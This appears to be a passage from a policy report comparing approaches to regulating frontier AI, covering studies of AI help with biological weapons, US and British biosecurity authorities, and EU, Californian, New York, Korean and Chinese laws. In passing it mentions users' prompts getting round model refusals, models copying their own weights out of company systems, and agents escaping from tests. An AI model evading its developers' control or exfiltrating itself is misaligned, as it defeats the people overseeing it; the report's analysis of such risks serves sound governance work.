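They compare preventing catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI to nuclear safety, where regulators control materials and facilities because waiting for an accident would be unacceptable. Their examples of such harm are the misuse of models to create biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced systems. So even the leading argument against regulating models allows for regulating them in these two cases, if the evidence is good enough.

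Wang and colleagues still want regulators to look beyond the model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to turn an idea into genetic data, turn the data into a living organism, and then grow, test and spread it. Several of these steps need materials, equipment and skill. Controls on materials may still work if AI mainly makes information easier to get, but they become somewhat less effective if it helps people find substitutes for the controlled materials.

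### The case for regulating frontier developers directly

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the opposing case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They accept that sector rules are valuable but expect them to leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. Their reasoning starts from three problems.

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall error falls as they add compute and data, but a specific ability may improve suddenly. Abilities may also emerge after release, when users find better ways to prompt the model, train it further or connect it to other software. For example, telling a model to reason step by step improved its results on many problems without changing the model itself. A regulator that watches only banks and hospitals could miss a new ability that someone outside those sectors discovers.

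Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed part of this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the test, while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the digits are independent, its chance of a correct answer rises from 3% (0.5^5) to 33% (0.8^5) to 77% (0.95^5).

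This is a good objection to the idea that abilities appear suddenly. It is less reassuring about safety, because a person following a laboratory procedure may also need to get every step right. Better measurements might give developers earlier warning, but only if they think to measure the relevant skill.

The second problem Anderljung and colleagues identify is that deployed models are hard to make safe. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. The same ability can also be useful or harmful depending on who is asking, and the developer often can't tell who that is. Sector regulators face this problem too, and although they can inspect the firms they regulate, they can't inspect criminals or hostile governments.

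The third problem is that models spread, and once copies are circulating, a rule for the developer comes too late to stop them. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted copies online against its terms. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though their version was less capable than ChatGPT.

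One objection to regulating developers at all is that strict rules for the first developer only delay the risks if others can soon reproduce its model. Anderljung and colleagues say this often happens within a year or two. They would answer that regulators should therefore act before release, and that society also needs other defences, such as having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. The delay might help society build those defences, but a national regulator can't do much about a foreign developer that publishes its model.

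The paper proposes safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement. The strongest option is to require a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one. The paper cites American rules on dangerous pathogens, under which most people who possess certain agents must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. Those rules apply to laboratories before anything has gone wrong, as a development licence would to AI developers.

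They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, because those models did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. They also warned that early rules could become outdated, burden safety research and strengthen large companies.

That last worry is a common objection to the proposal. Several of the 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could more easily afford a licensing process than small competitors could. AI Now cites an estimate that fees from applicant companies fund 65% of the FDA's work, and argues that this gives industry leverage over the agency. Anderljung and colleagues suggest safeguards such as independent experts and waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry. Sector regulators are also vulnerable to capture, and have had longer to become close to their industries.

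### Lessons from medicines, banks and carbon emissions

Smakman and Davies looked for evidence in how Britain regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. They commissioned a case study of each, based on interviews, workshops and existing research. They acknowledge that none of the three closely matches AI, but all involve complex systems and powerful companies.

Smakman and Davies' first lesson is that regulators need independence, resources and powers in statute. The 2023 white paper offered regulators little of this. They wanted to keep Britain's existing arrangements and add new powers to connect them, including a legal basis for the institute that tests frontier models. They note that Britain's other regulatory systems grew in response to harm, and argue that a government can set up an AI regulator before harm occurs and adjust its role as evidence comes in.

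Smakman and Davies found that voluntary schemes are no substitute for a regulator that can enforce its decisions, and that companies shouldn't design the tests they have to pass. This is a problem for codes of practice if developers have too much influence over their contents. They also warn against giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote growth or innovation, which in medicines and finance could compromise safety without much public benefit.

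Regulators had a weaker record on monitoring after release, which Smakman and Davies attribute partly to a lack of resources. They still recommend such monitoring for AI, because a system can behave differently with new data or in a new setting. They also recommend an ombudsman for people harmed by AI.

The study makes a clearer case for public authority over AI than for any particular regulator. Medicines and finance are regulated sectors, and their regulators are effective partly because they have the powers that Smakman and Davies want for AI.

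### Where the sides really disagree

Economy-wide and sector-based approaches to AI regulation differ mainly over the model itself. On loans, medical devices and hiring, they differ less than their names suggest. The EU relies on financial supervisors to enforce its economy-wide law, and Anderljung and colleagues want sector rules alongside frontier rules. They take no position on whether a new or existing agency should oversee developers.

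One disagreement is over what testing a model before it is used can show. Anderljung and colleagues would base release decisions on such tests, while Wang and colleagues doubt that they reveal concrete harms. The doubt seems justified for a broad question such as whether a model is fair. A test for biological uplift can be narrower because it can focus on a particular laboratory task, but it still can't show whether participants could obtain the materials for a weapon.

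Another disagreement is over how much evidence regulators need before they act. Wang and colleagues want evidence of a plausible risk before regulators target the technology. Anderljung and colleagues think it is prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, because a model may be impossible to withdraw by the time the evidence is clear. Better tests would narrow this disagreement but wouldn't end it, since people also differ on whether it is worse to burden a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

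They also differ on when duties should begin. Sector regulators usually become involved when a firm uses or sells a product, and the EU's negotiators exempted research before release. Anderljung and colleagues want oversight to start during development, because someone could steal a model before its release and the developer may already be using it internally. A check just before release might be enough for biological misuse by customers, but it would often be too late for autonomy risk, because an agent can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

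## 2023 to 2026: help with biological weapons and the authorities it touches

Wang and colleagues would let regulators target a model itself if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The risk from biological weapons is plainly severe enough, but it is less clear how much a model adds to what a determined person could already learn and do.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, tried and failed to make effective biological weapons in the 1990s. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to specific gaps in the group's knowledge, which they think current AI could plausibly have filled.

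The first large studies of uplift tested planning and written answers, not laboratory work. In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research institute, reported on teams that planned mock biological attacks. The difference in viability between plans made with a language model and plans made with only the internet was not statistically significant. Soon afterwards OpenAI published a test of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. Those with access to GPT-4 scored slightly higher for accuracy, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

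### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

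Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them. The developers' usual filters for dangerous biology questions were off. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

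The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

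Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those using AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. This made the trial easier than a real attempt, but AI might also help with the parts it left out.

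The models' age matters more. The trial began in June 2025 with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in its last weeks. Anthropic alone has since released several more capable generations. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst frontier models could do. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

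### What developers have concluded about their own models

Developers have set their own thresholds for biological risk since 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has a similar framework. Each company promises stronger safeguards once its models reach a specified level of ability.

In 2025 the companies began applying those safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for its own threshold. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the Boston trial,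 which found no significant uplift. That result is consistent with Anthropic's precaution, because the trial tested whether uplift was large enough to detect, not whether serious uplift could be ruled out.

Anthropic's 2026 judgements went further. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic's tests included expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, according to the system card's contents.

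Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible" because it had added safeguards, including filters that check conversations as they happen, limits on who can get an exemption from the filters, and security against theft of the model. The rating therefore depends partly on the filters and would not hold for a stolen copy that ran without them.

By September 2026 Anthropic was selling the same model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Such safeguards also hinder legitimate users. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that an earlier version handed a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions to an older model.

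Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for that threshold dated from May. If models improve faster than people can write tests, a finding that a model is below a threshold becomes less reassuring.

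Outside evaluators can check some of this, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that access varies by developer, that developers often define the scope of the testing, and that they have no obligation to act on the findings.

### A developer finds that its next model helps novices

Suppose an American developer has trained a model and plans to offer it to customers in the United States and Britain in six weeks. In the company's own trial, novices with the model completed a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices without it. The model's safety filters aren't ready. Nobody outside the company has used the model, so nobody has committed a crime with it. Several American authorities might seem to have jurisdiction.

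Under the **select agent programme**, the US health and agriculture departments jointly regulate a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Congress ordered controls on transfers in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and extended them to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. Anderljung and colleagues cited these rules in support of licensing AI developers. The rules apply long before any harm, but only when someone possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent, and an AI model is not one. If a developer kept listed pathogens to test its model's advice, the programme would cover that laboratory but not the model's release.

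**Research funding rules.** In July 2026 the White House adopted the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Researchers and institutions that receive federal life-science funding can lose it for up to five years if they fail to report prohibited work. The policy explicitly does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of novel biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. This monitoring might bring a model to the government's attention, but the policy gives the group no power over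 the model's developer. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping such research at all American organisations would take a statute.

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can screen requests by checking whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 required the framework to be revised.

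The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. It requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block jobs that the software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

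It improves on a system in which suppliers vouched for themselves. But private laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen, and an AI developer is neither a supplier nor, usually, a customer. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers. Neither it nor a similar House bill had become law by mid-November.

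**Export controls** come closest to reaching the developer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the next administration dropped the rule before it took effect but kept controls on some DNA synthesis equipment and software. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows a customer will use its product to make biological weapons.

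The department can also notify a single company that a particular item now needs a licence, and it could do this before the release. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so a developer that cannot tell which customers are foreign might have to hold the model back from everyone. The department would first have to learn of the test results, though, and export law does not require the developer to report them. Export law is also an odd tool for the purpose, because giving an American novice in the United States access to the model is not an export.

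**The Food and Drug Administration.** The developer makes no medical claim for its model, so the FDA has no device to review.

The FTC can enforce consumer protection law against the developer, as it can against most American companies. It can act against deception, so a company that advertised biological safeguards it did not have would be at risk, but the less a company promises, the less this power applies. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial injury. To use that power here, it would probably have to persuade a court that victims of a future attack count as injured consumers and that the release, as well as the attacker, would have caused their injuries. It has no general power to review products before release.

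### The same release in Britain

British laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) before they start riskier work with genetically modified organisms, and HSE inspectors can prohibit an activity that threatens serious injury. The 1974 statute that created the HSE is much broader, and requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose the public to health and safety risks. Read literally, this duty could cover an AI company with staff in London. The HSE does not appear to have brought such a case, and it describes its role in AI mainly in terms of workplaces and the products used there.

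In October 2024 the British government published guidance asking suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. The guidance is voluntary and does not address AI developers' release of models. American rules may affect British suppliers too. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for access to the US market could put commercial pressure on suppliers abroad to screen.

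**Criminal law.** The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it an offence, punishable by life imprisonment, to develop, produce or acquire a biological weapon. The police can arrest people for attempts and conspiracies, so they need not wait for an attack. Assisting a crime can also be an offence, but the main offences of this kind require intent or a belief that the crime will happen. A developer who worries that an unknown customer might misuse a model probably has neither that intent nor that belief.

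The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives British ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety. The power is aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, and Rough found in October that ministers had not used it.

| Authority or rule | What it governs | What triggers it | When it can act | Does it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent programme | Listed pathogens and toxins | Possession, use or transfer | Before a laboratory starts work | Only if the developer holds a listed agent |
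| US research funding policy | Federally supported life science | An application or grant | Before and during research | Only as a grant recipient; computational work is largely exempt |
| US DNA screening policy | DNA purchases by federally funded researchers | An order or machine purchase | Before the supplier ships | No |
| US export controls | Goods, software and technology going to foreigners | A listed item, a known weapons use or a notice to the company | Before export | Possibly, if Commerce imposes a licence requirement |
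| FDA | Medical products | A medical purpose | Before sale | Only if the developer sells a medical product |
| FTC | Unfair or deceptive business practices | A misleading claim or likely consumer injury | Mostly after release | Yes, but with no mandate for weapons |
| HSE | Workplace safety and laboratory work with organisms | Notifiable work or a serious risk | Before an injury | Unclear and apparently untested |
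| British screening guidance | DNA suppliers and customers | An order | Before the supplier ships | No |
| British criminal law | Weapons offences, including attempts and assistance | A criminal act with the required intent or belief | During preparation | Only if the developer knowingly assists |

None of these regimes requires the developer to report the results to anyone when they come in. The Commerce Department could have both a mandate and the power to stop a release, but it has no routine way to learn of the danger. The FTC has power over the company but no mandate to address the risk. The biosecurity authorities have a mandate and good sources of information, but these cover laboratories and orders rather than AI developers. None of them therefore meets the test of ownership as it applies to the developer. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union do place duties directly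 on frontier developers.

### The case for controlling materials and criminal acts

Many biosecurity specialists would say this exercise looks for an owner in the wrong place. A weapon needs material, and a company can refuse to ship dangerous DNA wherever the attacker's knowledge came from. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, regard synthetic DNA as an outstanding point for controlling biotechnology. They work for Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the Boston trial.

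Freely downloadable models strengthen this argument. An order to one American developer cannot recall a foreign model that people already run on their own computers without filters, but DNA screening still works against its users. The laboratory trial also supports the argument, because if most beginners fail even with AI and a fully equipped laboratory, skill and equipment remain serious obstacles. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also counts trained staff, specialised equipment and DNA suppliers among the remaining barriers to misuse.

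Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% screen, that 90% of those catch a dangerous order, and that an attacker chooses a supplier at random. Screening then stops 72% of attempts (0.8 × 0.9) and lets 28% through. This fairly cheap measure could therefore offset about a 3.6-fold increase (1 ÷ 0.28) in the number of people capable of trying. But a real attacker would look for a supplier that does not screen, so Monrad and colleagues also want buyers to be unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

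In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in rules that fall on other industries, but they supported this one partly because they expect AI to erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from most people. That is a good reason to strengthen DNA screening, but it also seems to be a reason to regulate AI itself.

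A defender of material controls could fairly object that the test of ownership is biased against such controls. The test counts only authorities that can make the *developer* act before harm occurs, so an authority that stops attackers by other means fails automatically. If the risk is an attack using synthetic DNA, a statute covering every supplier could satisfy a fairer test without any controls on the model. The Commerce Department would have the mandate, reports of flagged orders would give it the information, and suppliers would have to refuse dangerous sales.

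That statute does not exist yet, and it would cover only part of the problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University stresses that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the new American policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Her comments appear in Wang Fang's (王方, 2026) *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. NIST has also taken on much of the work without assured funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) argues more broadly that the authorities lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that a hostile state could bypass commercial screening altogether, though it would also have less need for a chatbot's help.

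Timing is another weakness. A DNA supplier sees one order at a time and cannot know that a developer is about to give millions of people a model that is much better at teaching laboratory work. The agency that sets the supplier's screening standards also learns about the model only when the public does. With a few months' notice, the agency could test its software against the new model's designs or bring forward a deadline.

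Material controls deserve priority where they work, especially against users of models that no regulator can recall. But they are a poor substitute for deciding whether to release a model that is still on its developer's servers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want both binding DNA screening and federal rules for models that pass set levels of computing power and biological capability.

The European Commission has proposed a way to connect biosecurity oversight with AI regulation. Its draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would make suppliers of sensitive biological products check their customers and report suspicious transactions. It would also create a biosecurity advisory group to monitor biological AI models. If the group suspected that a model posed a "biological systemic risk", it could alert EU institutions and, where relevant, refer the matter to the authorities that enforce the AI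 Act.

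## 2025 and 2026: laws aimed at the developers of frontier models

The American developer whose unreleased model doubled novices' success in the laboratory owed no report to any biosecurity authority, but it may owe one to other bodies. Duties on the developers of the largest models began to apply in the European Union in August 2025 and in California and South Korea in January 2026, and New York's will begin on 1 January 2027. China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023. The United States has no federal statute imposing such duties on developers, but in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to take two models off the market.

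### The European Union's two classes of model

The EU Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The developer must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

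Stricter duties for systemic risk apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission is now reviewing. The amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the developer to manage those risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and test it by trying to make it misbehave. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights is exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

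The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before a large training run, so the Commission may hear of a model months before anyone can buy it. None of the biosecurity authorities gets notice this early.

### How the Code of Practice works

The Act's articles don't list the systemic risks or explain how to evaluate a model, although its preamble mentions biological weapons and loss of control. These details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must satisfy the Commission some other way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed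 only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories to that chapter must assess and manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Suppose the developer with the worrying laboratory result has signed the Code and wants to sell its model in Europe. It should already have decided how much biological risk it would accept. If the trial shows more risk than that, the developer has to add safeguards, such as the filters it hasn't finished, and assess the risk again. It can go ahead only once it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

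The developer then writes a Model Report that justifies this judgement. The report must also explain how the developer chose its outside evaluators, or why it used none. The Commission's AI Office gets the report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. Customers could therefore be using the model for three weeks before officials can read the full analysis.

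The developer must repeat the assessment before it releases a change that undermines its original justification, such as giving the model new tools. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. These reports should cover wider changes, such as more efficient training methods or a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

Under the Code, executives who run research or products can also be responsible for managing the risks, but a different executive should do the monitoring. The old American guidance for banks separated a model's developers from its validators for much the same reason.

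The deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks.

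The breaches the Code mentions include a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. But the Act exempts work before release, apart from testing in real-world conditions. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess risks that stem from a model's development, or with the Code's commitment to report incidents across the model's whole life. It matters a great deal for autonomy risk, but less for biological uplift, because the developer has to report its test results when it releases the model. The Commission's inquiries into agents that escaped from tests may show how it interprets the exemption.

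### The Commission's powers since 2 August 2026

The European Commission had no formal power to enforce developers' duties during the first year they applied. Its AI Office instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. The Commission says these dialogues remain its first choice, and that it may use its new powers where dialogue proves insufficient.

The new powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules* (2026) lists biological incidents and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

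Suppose independent scientists find that a model already on sale gives dangerous help with pathogens. The Act's 60-member scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission can then demand the developer's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The office can also test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.

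If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Lawfare describes these powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it can file its report and start selling on the same day. The articles on alerts, evaluations and withdrawals set no overall deadline. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

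The Commission also might not use its powers. Schwab and colleagues discuss the view of Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The most important of these companies are American, so a withdrawal order could lead to a trade dispute. The Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

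The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many of the Act's rules but not these. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, machinery and toys, according to National Law Review.

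The main reason was that technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley explains that companies would have had to show that they complied before the benchmarks were finished. The duties on general-purpose models, the AI Office's enforcement powers and most of the transparency rules kept their original dates.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. There are exceptions for regulated products and for systems that financial supervisors oversee. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This should reduce the loss of information between developers and the firms that use their models.

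Because of the delay, a bank's credit-scoring system won't face the EU Act's high-risk requirements until the end of 2027, while the developer of a frontier model already has to manage the risk of biological weapons under the Act. Until then, the bank's supervisor still regulates it under the older rules.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts it in the EU's top class but outside the Californian law. The Californian law also excludes any more efficient model trained with fewer operations than its threshold, however capable the model is.

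The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the dangers that developers must manage include models that help with biological weapons or evade the control of their developers or users.

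A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

That last duty is unusual because it covers models that nobody outside the company has used. The developer of the model that helps novices would have to publicly describe its risk assessment on the day of release. If its own staff were already using the model, it might have to report to the state sooner, but only on the risks of that internal use.

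Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, but nobody can use the law to block a release. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class, compared with 3% in the EU.

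New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

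The amendments also created an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. So one of the few American bodies set up to oversee frontier developers will belong to a sector regulator. The office has some of the advantages that helped financial supervisors move early, but it can't withdraw a developer's licence, because developers don't need one.

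### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results of this work to the science ministry.

Besides the threshold of 10^26 operations, the decree that implements the Act sets two conditions. The system must use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of wide and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model in Korea or abroad met all three requirements. The Act doesn't name biological weapons or loss of control, and it sets no deadline for reporting an incident. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine of 30 million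 won, roughly $20,000, would be small for a frontier developer.

China's main rules have no compute threshold. The Cyberspace Administration and six other authorities issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, including through a programming interface. They exclude research and products that the public in China can't use.

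Providers must train on data from lawful sources and keep prohibited content out of the results. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. Officials can ask about the training data and the algorithm, and can suspend a service in serious cases.

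*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of privacy. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

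The 31 risks do not include biological uplift or loss of control. Under the document, providers should be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and should pay attention to AI's possible use in making biological weapons, but there is no test for either risk. A model could therefore pass the content tests and still help a trained user with a pathogen.

Chinese experts have since called for more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut systems down. The report is not a statement of Chinese government policy.

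| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models; strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, on terms close to California's | Systems at 10^26 or more that meet two further conditions | Services open to the public in China, whatever the compute |
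| Biological weapons named | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only in technical guidance |
| Autonomy risk named | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only in technical guidance |
| Testing or disclosure | Evaluation; report to the AI Office by release | Published framework and release report; regular summaries on internal use | Published safety framework | Risk assessment; results sent to the ministry | Security assessment and registration |
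| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | None in the Act | 4 hours for many serious network incidents, under a separate rule |
| Power to stop a model | Restrict, withdraw or recall | None | None | Order to stop a violation | Suspend the service |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won | Depends on the statute breached |
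| Enforcing body | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the financial regulator | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |

### One escape under five sets of rules

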